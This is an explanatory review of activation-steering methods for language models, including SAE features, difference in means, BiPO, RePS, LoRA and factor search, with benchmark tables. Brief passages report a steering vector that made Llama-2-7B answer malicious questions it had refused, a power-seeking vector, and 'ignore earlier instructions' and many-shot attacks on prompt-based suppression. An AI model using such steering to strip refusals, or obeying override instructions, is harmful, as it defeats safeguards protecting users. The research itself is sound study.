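A description of what activates a feature is often a poor guide to what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe what activates features in Gemma-2-2B and how those features affect the output. Among the features with reliable descriptions, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. The paper gives the example of a feature that responds to words about cats but promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Choosing AxBench features for steering by these descriptions also worked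 better than choosing them by the output score.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch between discovery scores and steering effects. When researchers selected features by the size of a discovery coefficient, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the features' measured steering effects, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the setting. Using more features doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), steering didn't improve steadily under any ranking method as researchers added more top-ranked features, because weak or harmful features began to outweigh the useful ones.

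### Better labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) focused on the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, then checked how well a high share predicted each tag.

They scored each match with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, adjusted for how common the tag is. Precision is the share of the feature's selected posts that have the tag, and recall is the share of tagged posts that the feature selects. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

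They tested the matches on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with tags from 11 forums. For each match, they clamped the feature at 20 strengths and generated answers to 20 AlpacaEval instructions. They used some of the answers to choose the strength and the rest to score it. They describe choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a separate strength for each concept.

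Features from several forums scored about 0.6, similar to LoRA's score on the same model in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores without listing them, so this comparison is approximate. They tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums fairly test whether it generalises. As a control, they steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using their Neuronpedia labels. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores, so the new test procedure alone doesn't explain the gain.

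Better names explain only part of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random ones under the old Neuronpedia labels. The output-score filter added only a modest amount, which is surprising given how much it helped in Arad and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a feature that reliably follows a broad topic, such as baseball, is more likely to influence the output than one that responds to a single token.

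The evidence is weaker than the paper's title, which says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting still scored higher overall, and it also improved with the simpler Stack Exchange labels. LoRA and the difference in means might improve too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with AxBench's published scores for those methods, which were measured on other concepts. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it. However, some of their scores are too low because the judge sometimes gave a concept grade of 0 to answers that contained the topic, such as an answer about a horse for the label "cavalry".

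Much of the disagreement arises from whether a study chooses the concept or the feature first. AxBench starts with a fixed list of concepts and tests the feature whose label matches each one. Jørgensen and Hansen search for the features and labels that fit together best, and Arad and colleagues discard features that have little effect. Their results show that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but not that it contains one for whatever concept a developer has in mind. AxBench's low score is more relevant to a developer who starts with a concept, at least when the labels are automatic.

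### Recent refinements

Other researchers have tried to improve the difference-in-means method. They mostly tested their changes on traits and opinions, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and sentiment, so their gains may not carry over to AxBench's concepts.

Zhao and colleagues use an SAE to clean up the activations before computing a direction. They rank the SAE's features by the gap between their average values on positive and negative examples, divided by the sum of the variances within the two sets. They then multiply the values of the top features by a factor of 10 to 100, rebuild the activations and compute the direction as usual. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the success rates as follows:

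| Concept | Difference in means | Denoised | Probe | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Myopic reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

Denoising helped in all twelve comparisons, but the smallest gain, for corrigibility, amounts to a single answer. The denoised versions also had two extra settings to tune, the number of features and the multiplier, which may account for some of the gain. Denoising helped probes more on average than it helped the difference in means, as expected if probe directions contain more noise.

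Torop and colleagues still use the ordinary difference in means but add it inside the attention heads. A token's query determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and the values determine what information it takes from them. Concepts were easier to detect in the queries and values than in the heads' outputs, so they computed separate directions for each. Steering the queries makes the model pay more attention to tokens that match the direction, while steering the values adds a fixed vector to the head's output. Their method came first in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, scoring up to 19.1% higher than the runner-up.

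Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, argue that a concept such as sentiment varies along many directions at once, so they replace the single direction with a matrix called a conceptor. They collect activations from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment and find the principal directions of the combined set. The matrix multiplies an activation's component along each direction by s / (s + 1/a²), where s is the training activations' mean squared component along that direction and a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 10, an activation keeps 99% of its component along a direction with s = 1, half where s = 0.01, and about 1% where s = 0.0001. The matrix therefore preserves the directions common in texts about the concept and shrinks the rest, so the change it makes depends on the activation.

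Success was the share of 500 prompts on which a classifier scored the steered answer higher than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no effect. For sentiment on Gemma-2-2B, conceptors reached 0.68 and the difference in means reached 0.56. The gap was much smaller for political leaning (0.53 versus 0.50) and depression (0.54 versus 0.50).

The comparison with conceptors uses a version of the difference in means that averages activations over positive and negative sentences together, then subtracts the average over random sentences. The resulting direction points towards sentiment in general, whereas the usual method gives a direction from negative to positive, so the result doesn't show how conceptors compare with the usual method.

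Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report how often steering produced degenerate text, which they identified by answers more than twice their normal length. When they blended the filtered activation with the original, 13% of conceptor configurations produced degenerate text, against 30% for their difference in means. Replacing the original activation outright steered more strongly but produced degenerate text in 38% of configurations.

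## Directions trained by gradient descent and the losses they use

Gradient descent, unlike the difference in means, trains the direction for its effect on the model's answers. A training program adds the vector to the model's activations, measures the probability of an answer containing the concept, and adjusts the vector to increase that probability. The program's measure of success is called the loss, and the choice of loss greatly affects how well the vector scores. On one set of AxBench concepts, vectors trained with three different losses scored 0.217, 0.788 and 0.892.

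### How one training step works

Each training step uses a few instructions, each with a target answer. The program feeds each instruction and its answer to the model together, adds αv to every token's activation at the chosen layer, and looks up the probability the model gives each token of the answer. The model predicts each token from the instruction and the target's earlier tokens, not from its own output, which is called teacher forcing. One pass therefore covers the whole answer without generating any text.

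The program combines these probabilities into the loss, a single number that falls as the steered model gets closer to what the developer wants. It then works backwards from the loss through the upper layers to find the gradient, which shows how a small change in each entry of v would affect the loss. The optimiser moves v a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins. The calculation uses the model's weights but never changes them.

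Because the program adds the same αv to the activation at every token, the gradient for v is α times the sum of the gradients for those activations. A change to v that would help at one token but hurt at most others mostly cancels out. This makes it hard for a single vector to memorise dozens of different answers, and pushes it towards what those answers have in common.

Wu and colleagues took five to eight minutes to train for one concept with RePS on Gemma-2-9B. They chose to go through 72 examples 18 times in batches of six, for a total of 216 steps.

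### The language-modelling loss

The simplest loss is the one developers use for ordinary fine-tuning. Write x for the instruction, y for a target answer of k tokens, and p(… ; αv) for a probability from the model with αv added. The language-modelling loss is

L(v) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ; αv), summed over i = 1 to k.

Suppose a target answer about baking a cake contains the words "bet on butter", and each word is one token. Without steering, the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.1. They contribute 6.9, 0.7 and 2.3 to the loss, a total of 9.9. If a change in v raises the probability of "bet" to 0.1 without changing the others, the total falls to 5.3. Words that already fit the question contribute little to the loss, so most of the possible reduction comes from words the unsteered model would hardly ever write in that context. For an unusual concept, many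 of those words express the concept.

This loss uses only the 72 answers that contain the concept. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used it to train a vector at a fixed steering factor of 1, which averaged 0.026, the lowest score of any method they tested. The loss itself did not cause the low score, because in the RePS paper a vector trained with the same loss, but with a random factor at each step, scored between 0.568 and 0.788 on the same models.

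### ReFT-r1, one direction for detecting and steering

AxBench introduced a more successful method called ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning. It learns one direction v that both detects the concept and induces it. The detection score of token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · v),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the strength of the push depends on these scores. The program takes the k highest scores in the text, averages them, and adds v multiplied by that average to every token:

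hᵢ ← hᵢ + (average of the k highest scores) × v.

The loss is the language-modelling loss plus a penalty equal to a setting λ times the sum of all the scores outside the top k.

Suppose five tokens have scores of 0, 6, 1, 4 and 0, and k = 2. The two highest scores average 5, so the program adds 5v to all five tokens. The remaining scores sum to 1, which adds λ to the loss. This penalty drives scores towards zero on most tokens, so v responds to only a few places in the text. The scaling ties detection to steering, because if no token's activation had a positive component along v, the program would add nothing and v could not make the target answer more likely. After training, Wu and colleagues steer with v in the usual way, by adding it at a strength they choose separately.

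ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the difference in means, with an average AUROC of 0.938 against 0.942, and steered much better:

| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |

ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one, where prompting scored about 1.07. Its advantage over the other steering methods did not depend on the steering strength chosen. At any given instruct score, it had the highest concept score of the directions tested.

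Wu and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering together may be key to further progress. Their results in the RePS paper count against this. The plain vector with random training factors, which has no detection component, scored 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580 in the same four settings, higher than ReFT-r1 in each. ReFT-r1's top-k scaling may have helped mainly by varying the steering strength during training and keeping it in a useful range. But the two papers tuned their methods separately, which may explain some of the difference.

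### Preference losses and BiPO

Training with the language-modelling loss makes an answer with the concept more likely but does not compare it with an alternative. A preference loss uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and falls as the first becomes more likely relative to the second. In one training pair from the RePS paper, the instruction is a question about what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemistry. The preferred answer compares fixed assets to protein structures that support an organisation's metabolism. The other answer gives a textbook definition, with property and equipment as examples.

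Most preference losses for steering descend from a method for fine-tuning whole models, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Suppose each answer y to an instruction x has a reward r(x, y), and a developer wants a model with high average reward that stays close to the original, or reference, model. A setting β controls how much departures from the reference model cost. The best possible model then gives each answer the probability

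π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as σ(difference in rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z(x) depends only on the instruction, which both answers share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The resulting loss requires only the probabilities of the two answers under the two models, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the rewards.

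Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted this loss to steering vectors and called the result bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. The steered model takes the place of π and the same model without steering takes the place of π_ref. Only v changes during training. With y_c for the answer with the concept and y_p for the plain answer, the loss for one pair is

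− log σ( dβ { log [p(y_c | x ; dv) / p(y_c | x)] − log [p(y_p | x ; dv) / p(y_p | x)] } ).

Each training step sets d to +1 or −1 at random. When d = +1, the program adds v, and the loss falls as y_c becomes more probable relative to y_p. When d = −1, it subtracts v, and the loss falls as y_p becomes more probable relative to y_c. This trains a vector that produces the behaviour when added and the opposite behaviour when subtracted.

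Cao and colleagues designed BiPO to correct a weakness in directions computed from multiple-choice questions. To compute such a direction, researchers insert an answer letter and use the model's activation at that letter, but the text the model writes next may not match the letter. In one test, the researchers asked whether to keep some buried gold, inserted the letter for keeping it and added a wealth-seeking vector, but the model went on to recommend honesty.

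BiPO worked well on traits. On Llama-2-7B, adding a power-seeking vector raised GPT-4's grade for power-seeking from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 4, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1.2. Another vector raised the share of a set of malicious questions that the model answered from 0% to 73%, while vectors computed from activations left it at 0%. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also used BiPO, to make Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

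### Why BiPO may struggle with unusual concepts

In the RePS paper, BiPO scored only about 0.2 on AxBench's concepts in every Gemma-2 setting. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because BiPO depends on the unsteered model. It measures each answer only by how far the answer's probability has moved from its value under that model, and an answer about cake that is full of casino terms, for example, is extremely improbable without steering.

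An invented example shows how this could stop training too early. Suppose the unsteered model gives a 100-token plain answer a log-probability of −100 and a 100-token casino answer −300. After some training, the steered model gives them −110 and −260. The casino answer has gained 40 and the plain answer has lost 10, so with β = 0.1 the number inside σ is 0.1 × (40 + 10) = 5. The loss is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, so further training on this pair can barely reduce it. Yet under the steered model, the plain answer is still e¹⁵⁰ times as likely as the casino answer, because its log-probability is 150 higher.

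The same change would be enough for many traits. If an ambitious answer to a question about becoming president started with a log-probability of −120 and a modest one with −100, raising the first by 40 and lowering the second by 10 would bring them to −80 and −110. The BiPO loss would again be 0.007, but the ambitious answer would now be far more likely than the modest one.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a fixed factor of 1, but drew factors from 2 to 20 when training Gemma-2 vectors with the other losses. A fixed factor also ruined the language-modelling vector in AxBench, so it may account for some of BiPO's low score. Training BiPO with random positive and negative factors would separate the two causes.

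Wu and colleagues also cite a Google DeepMind report as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. *Steering Gemini Using BiPO Vectors* (Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues, 2025) found that the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by more than 10% on the first version of Gemini 1.5. The team ended the project because prompting worked much better on the second version and the vectors did not beat it. The vectors lost their advantage over prompting, but this does not show that they fail on large models. TruthfulQA scores are also weak evidence of how well the vectors induce unusual content.

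### Length normalisation in SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model from the preference loss. Their reward for an answer y with |y| tokens is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log p(y | x).

Dividing by length is necessary because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. If a model gives every token a log-probability of −1, a 60-token answer totals −60 and a 100-token answer totals −100, even though each token is equally likely. If these totals were the rewards, training on pairs where the preferred answer is longer would have to inflate the probability of long answers just to make up for their length. With averages, both answers score −1. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation.

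SimPO requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other answer's by a margin. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, gives the loss as − log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_p) − γ), where the margin γ is positive. Wu and colleagues based their steering loss on SimPO, keeping the averages but omitting the margin.

### RePS term by term

Wu and colleagues' loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS), trains the vector in two directions, as BiPO does, but treats them differently. One term trains the vector so that adding it induces the concept, and the other trains it so that removing its direction from the activations suppresses the concept.

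The positive term compares the two answers with αv added, where α is a random factor:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log p(y_c | x ; αv) − (1/|y_p|) log p(y_p | x ; αv).

The weight β⁺ depends on how unlikely the concept answer was without steering:

β⁺ = max( log p(y_p | x) − log p(y_c | x), 1 ).

The two cake answers have unsteered log-probabilities of −100 and −300, so β⁺ = −100 + 300 = 200. If the casino answer had been as likely as the plain one, the difference would have been 0 and β⁺ would have been 1, its minimum. The name "reference-free" is slightly loose because the unsteered model still sets this weight, although the steered probabilities are no longer measured against the unsteered ones.

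Before steering, the average log-probabilities per token are −3 for the casino answer and −1 for the plain one, so Δ⁺ = 200 × (−3) + 1 = −599. At the partly trained stage, the averages are −2.6 and −1.1, and Δ⁺ = −520 + 1.1 = −518.9. The loss for this term is − log σ(Δ⁺), which is almost exactly −Δ⁺ when Δ⁺ is so far below zero. The three losses compare as follows on the same pair:

| | Before steering | Partly trained |
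|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of casino answer | −300 | −260 |
| Log-probability of plain answer | −100 | −110 |
| BiPO loss | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Language-modelling loss | 300 | 260 |
| RePS loss, positive term | 599 | 519 |

RePS still updates the vector where BiPO has nearly stopped updating it. The example also shows that for a very unlikely answer, the positive term is nearly the same as the language-modelling loss, here multiplied by β⁺/|y_c| = 2, minus a contribution of about 1 from the plain answer. The preference for one answer over the other, which gives the method its name, has little influence unless the two answers start out about equally likely. Otherwise, the main difference from language modelling is that training pairs with a wider gap in likelihood get more weight.

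For the negative term, the program removes the direction from each activation:

h ← h − ReLU(h · u) u,

where u is v rescaled to length 1. With the earlier example of v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation (3, 1, 4) has a component of 5 along v and becomes (0, 1, 0). The ReLU leaves an activation unchanged if its component is negative. The plain answer is now the preferred one:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y_p|) log p(y_p | x ; v removed) − (1/|y_c|) log p(y_c | x ; v removed),

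with β⁻ = max( log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_p | x), 1 ). Because the plain answer is usually the more likely one, β⁻ is usually 1. The full loss is − log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

The negative term also trains the vector v to match a direction the model already uses. While the model processes an answer about casinos, its activations should carry information about casinos. If removing v's direction from those activations makes the next casino word less likely, the model was using that direction to continue the theme. A direction that makes casino words more likely when added, but that the model doesn't otherwise use, wouldn't lower this part of the loss.

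In the example, however, the negative term is much smaller than the positive one. If removing v changed nothing, Δ⁻ would be −1 + 3 = 2, giving a loss of 0.127, compared with 599 for the positive term. Wu and colleagues tried training without negative steering and rejected it after comparing scores on a few concepts. Bao and colleagues later kept only the positive term and also learned the steering factor. Their method scored 0.886 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.892 for full RePS. The negative term therefore seems to matter little for inducing concepts, though it may matter more for suppressing them.

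### How much RePS improves steering

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues compared the losses on two Gemma-2 models, with AxBench's lists of 500 concepts, and two Gemma-3 models, with 100 concepts. They gave each combination of loss and method the same stated tuning budget, 72 runs on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models, and judged the settings on three concepts. The scores for steering vectors were:

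| Loss | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

Excluding prompting, RePS scored highest in every column. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, it scored slightly higher than prompting, which scored 0.698, but prompting was clearly better on the other models.

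RePS's lead over language modelling is convincing at the earlier layer of each Gemma-2 model, at about 0.1. At the later layers it is about 0.04, slightly below the rule-of-thumb 0.05 for 500 concepts. The Gemma-3 gaps are 0.011 and 0.041, well within the uncertainty for 100 concepts. Wu and colleagues suggest that their more extensive tuning on the larger models helped every method. They also replaced the mismatched training instructions for Gemma-3, so RePS's advantage on Gemma-2 may partly reflect better tolerance of poor training data.

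The choice of tuning concepts could slightly favour RePS, because it was based only on RePS scores. RePS vectors were trained for ten random concepts, and the three concepts whose scores best tracked the average were kept. All the losses were then tuned on those three, which included concepts about gambling and biochemistry.

Evidence from another model family supports a real difference between the losses. When Bao and colleagues trained vectors on Qwen2.5-32B with random factors, those trained with the language-modelling loss scored 0.798 over 100 concepts and those trained with RePS scored 0.947. The gap of 0.149 is nearly three times its standard error, even if the two sets of scores are independent. It shrank to 0.063 when they learned the factor during training and used only RePS's positive term. Part of the benefit of a better loss may therefore come from a better match between the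 direction and its strength.

Wu and colleagues also found that the two losses usually produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction for the same concept, and that these vectors promote and suppress similar words when passed directly through the model's final step. The differences show at extreme strength. They asked a model which herbs to dry while steering it toward positive sentiments with a factor of 40. The RePS vector produced broken phrases about joyous gatherings and sunny moments, while the language-modelling vector produced mostly commas, short function words and the occasional "joyful". They take this as a sign that RePS learns something about whole sequences and that language modelling learns more about individual words. The judge's fluency grades followed similar trends for both, so the difference may have little effect on the overall score.

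Vectors trained with the language-modelling loss were better at detecting concepts in text but worse at steering. AxBench found the same mismatch between detection and steering among directions read from activations.

Wu and colleagues also used the trained vectors to suppress concepts. They applied the vectors with negative factors on instructions that asked for the concept, and replaced the concept grade c with 2 − c. A prompt telling the model to avoid the concept worked best, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for RePS vectors and 0.940 for language-modelling vectors. On Gemma-2, the language-modelling vectors scored slightly higher than RePS. RePS vectors did better than the prompt when users told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which can override a prompt but doesn't remove the change to the activations. In a test of this attack on Gemma-3-27B with 20 simple rules,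 such as using emojis, RePS vectors scored 0.734, while the prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. Against another attack, which fills the prompt with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour, RePS vectors on Gemma-3-12B did about as well as a prompt placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it.

### Why one direction can beat four

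LoRA and LoReFT can make more complex changes than a steering vector. LoReFT changes an activation h to h + U(Wᵀh + b − Uᵀh), where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. This replaces the activation's components along those vectors with new values that depend on the activation. At rank 4, which means four such vectors, and at the four layers where Wu and colleagues applied it, LoReFT has about 32 times as many trained numbers as one steering vector. LoRA at rank 4 similarly changes a weight matrix's output along four directions, by amounts that depend on the input.

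Wu and colleagues trained both methods with the same losses as the vectors:

| Method and loss | Gemma-2-2B, first list | Gemma-2-2B, second list | Gemma-2-9B, first list | Gemma-2-9B, second list | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
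| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS raised LoRA's score in every column, though by less than 0.01 on Gemma-3, and its effect on LoReFT was mixed. BiPO scored at most 0.209 with these methods, no better than with vectors.

Each Gemma-2 model has two concept lists. The vector steers from a single layer, and its score drops on the second list because that layer is later. LoRA and LoReFT use the same four layers for both lists, and their scores barely change. A developer can choose the layer, so it is fairer to compare the methods using the vector's better one. On that basis, the vector is about level with the rank-4 methods on Gemma-2-2B, well ahead on Gemma-2-9B and further ahead on Gemma-3.

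One explanation is overfitting, which Bao and colleagues found even at rank 1. Bringing one concept into any answer may require only one direction, and a more flexible method can also fit accidental features of the 72 training answers. A steering vector has little capacity to do this because it adds the same numbers to every activation. Some failed experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest that extra flexibility adds little. For example, they trained a small component to vary the vector's strength from token to token and gained almost nothing.

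But overfitting doesn't explain the scores well. Bao and colleagues observed overfitting on Gemma-2-2B, where rank-4 LoReFT compares best with vectors. LoReFT's worst results are on Gemma-3, whose training instructions matched the test instructions more closely. Something other than overfitting must explain at least part of that decline. The methods also differ in more than rank, since LoReFT changes only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, while the vector acts on every token.

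Poor tuning is a simpler explanation for the largest gaps. On Gemma-3, the search for vectors covered seven layers, while LoRA and LoReFT had fixed sets of four. The best learning rates for LoRA were 0.04 and 0.08 on Gemma-3-12B but 0.001 and 0.005 on Gemma-3-27B, which suggests the search had not found a reliable range. For LoReFT on Gemma-3-27B, Wu and colleagues write that reasonable performance would have taken an impractical number of tuning runs, and they list no chosen settings. Its scores of 0.129 and 0.436 therefore don't show how well LoReFT can perform.

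Tuning is less likely to explain the whole gap on Gemma-2-9B. AxBench tuned LoReFT separately on the same concepts and reached 0.777 with the language-modelling loss, compared with 0.722 in the RePS paper. That difference of 0.055 suggests roughly how much the setup can affect the score. The RePS vector's 0.892 is still 0.115 above the better LoReFT result, but the language-modelling vector's 0.788 is almost level with it. On this model, one direction therefore does about as well as four with the same loss, and the vector clearly leads only when trained with the RePS loss.

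## Choosing the steering factor by search

The steering factor sets how strongly a trained direction is applied. For most of the vector scores so far, researchers chose it by trying a list of values for each concept and keeping the one whose answers scored best. The usable range can be narrow. In AxBench's natural selection example, raising the factor from 1.0 to 1.2 turned a passable answer into one about picnics.

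### What happens as the factor grows

Wu and colleagues plotted average concept and instruct scores against the steering factor for each method in AxBench. The instruct score fell steadily for every method as the factor grew. The concept score rose and then fell at earlier layers, but kept rising at later layers, with small exceptions.

They don't explain the fall at earlier layers. Very strong steering may damage the text so badly that it no longer expresses anything, as with the string of commas and function words at a factor of 40 in the RePS paper. A change made at an earlier layer also passes through more layers afterward, where the damage can grow.

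An invented example shows why the overall score peaks at an intermediate steering factor. Suppose that containing the concept and staying on topic are independent, that every answer that does both gets grades of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5, and that all other answers score 0.

| Factor | Contain the concept | On topic | Both | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.15 |
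| 8 | 40% | 95% | 38% | 0.57 |
| 12 | 70% | 80% | 56% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 90% | 40% | 36% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.14 |

Raising the steering factor from 8 to 12 multiplies the share of answers with the concept by 1.75 and reduces the share of on-topic answers by only a sixth. Raising it from 12 to 16 multiplies the share with the concept by less than 1.3 and halves the on-topic share. The score peaks where the proportional loss in on-topic answers begins to exceed the proportional gain in answers with the concept.

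The best factor differs between concepts, partly because their directions differ in length and partly because a model mentions some subjects more readily than others. If a second concept had the same score curve shifted toward larger factors by 4, its best factor would be 16 instead of 12. Using 12 would lower its score from 0.84 to 0.57.

AxBench reduces these differences by multiplying each direction by the largest value its concept reaches on a set of texts, but Wu and colleagues still searched separately for every concept. The exact scale matters little once there is a search, because the search can make up for a different scale by picking a different factor. When they took the largest values for sparse autoencoder directions from their own evaluation texts instead of from Neuronpedia, the average score fell only from 0.165 to 0.152.

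### The search step by step

For each concept, factor selection in AxBench works as follows:

1. Split the concept's ten test instructions into two sets of five.
2. Have the steered model answer all ten instructions at each of 14 factors.
3. Have the judge give every answer its three grades, and combine them into an overall score.
4. Average the scores on the first five instructions for each factor, and keep the factor with the highest average.
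5. Report the average score at that factor on the other five instructions.

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues searched steering factors from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, plus 25, 30, 40 and 50, for the Gemma-2 models. For Gemma-3, they searched from 20 to 200 in steps of 20, plus 250, 300, 350 and 400.

The procedure produces many more answers than it scores:

| | One concept | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|
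| Steered answers | 140 | 70,000 |
| Judge calls | 420 | 210,000 |
| Answers that count towards the score | 5 | 2,500 |

A developer who wants a working factor but no test score can skip the second set of instructions. The search then takes 70 answers and 210 judge calls per concept. Prompting doesn't require this search because it has no factor to choose.

The judge costs little to run. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, so all 210,000 calls would cost about $25 if each used 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Generating the answers takes longer than judging them. In the RePS paper, inference took up to five minutes with answers of at most 128 tokens, and five to ten minutes with answers of up to 768. Training takes about as long, so a search can come close to doubling the time needed for each vector.

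Bao and colleagues object mainly that the search must be repeated for every new vector. The chosen factor also depends on the judge and the instructions used in the search. If the judge fails to recognise a concept, its scores can't guide the search, and a factor chosen on short general requests may not suit long technical ones.

### Fair and oracle scores

AxBench chooses the steering factor on one set of instructions and computes the reported score on another, which keeps the score fair. An oracle score is the highest average that any factor reached on the test instructions. A developer could only identify that factor after seeing the test results.

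Bao and colleagues give both scores for vectors with searched factors:

| Model | Fair score | Oracle score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.191 |

These gaps overstate what a better search could gain, because an oracle score is too high even when there is nothing to gain. Suppose two factors are equally good, and at each of them an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1.5 and otherwise scores 0. The true average is 0.90 for both. With five answers per factor, each factor averages three successes, but the luckier of the two averages 3.6. The oracle score is therefore about 1.08, and the extra 0.18 is due to luck. If all 14 factors were equally good, the oracle score would be about 1.40.

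Some instructions are hard at any strength, so real answers at two factors aren't fully independent, which reduces the effect of luck. Even so, the example shows that choosing between only two factors that are about equally good can produce a gap of the size Bao and colleagues found. Averaging over hundreds of concepts doesn't remove the gap, because picking the highest result raises the score for every concept.

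The fair score, by contrast, tends to be too low, because five answers are too few to reliably identify the best factor on the list, and the search sometimes picks a worse one. A search with unlimited instructions should therefore score between the fair and oracle scores, which are 0.877 and 1.022 on Gemma-2-9B. The two scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from poor choices, but this could be measured by choosing the factor on more instructions.

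Using the oracle score instead of the fair score can change a ranking. On Qwen2.5-32B, the steering vectors rank below prompting (1.060) on the fair score and above it on the oracle score. Only the fair comparison is meaningful, because the oracle score takes the steering vectors' highest of 14 results, which may be high by chance, and prompting gets no such selection.

Even a fair score depends on which five instructions are used to choose the steering factor. When Bao and colleagues tried random splits, the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 with the same vectors.

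### Training at a fixed factor

Training also needs a factor, because the program has to add αv to the activations before it can measure the loss. The simplest choice is to fix α at 1 and leave the strength to the later search. With the language-modelling loss, this worked very badly:

| Factor during training | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
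| Drawn at random from 2 to 20 | 0.663 | 0.788 |

Both rows include a search for the best factor after training. The fixed-factor scores come from AxBench and the others from the RePS paper, and the two papers' settings differ in more than the factor. On Gemma-2-2B, both vectors trained for about 36 steps, but the learning rate was 0.01 in AxBench and 0.04 in the RePS paper. Wu and colleagues also chose AxBench's training settings by how well the vectors detected concepts, which is a poor guide to how well they steer.

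The size of the steering term αv may explain much of the gap between AxBench and the RePS paper. The RePS paper used a higher learning rate, which with Adam let each step move an entry of v about four times as far. Its factors also averaged 11 instead of 1, so αv could change about 44 times as fast. In AxBench, the vector may not have had time to grow strong enough to change the model's answers.

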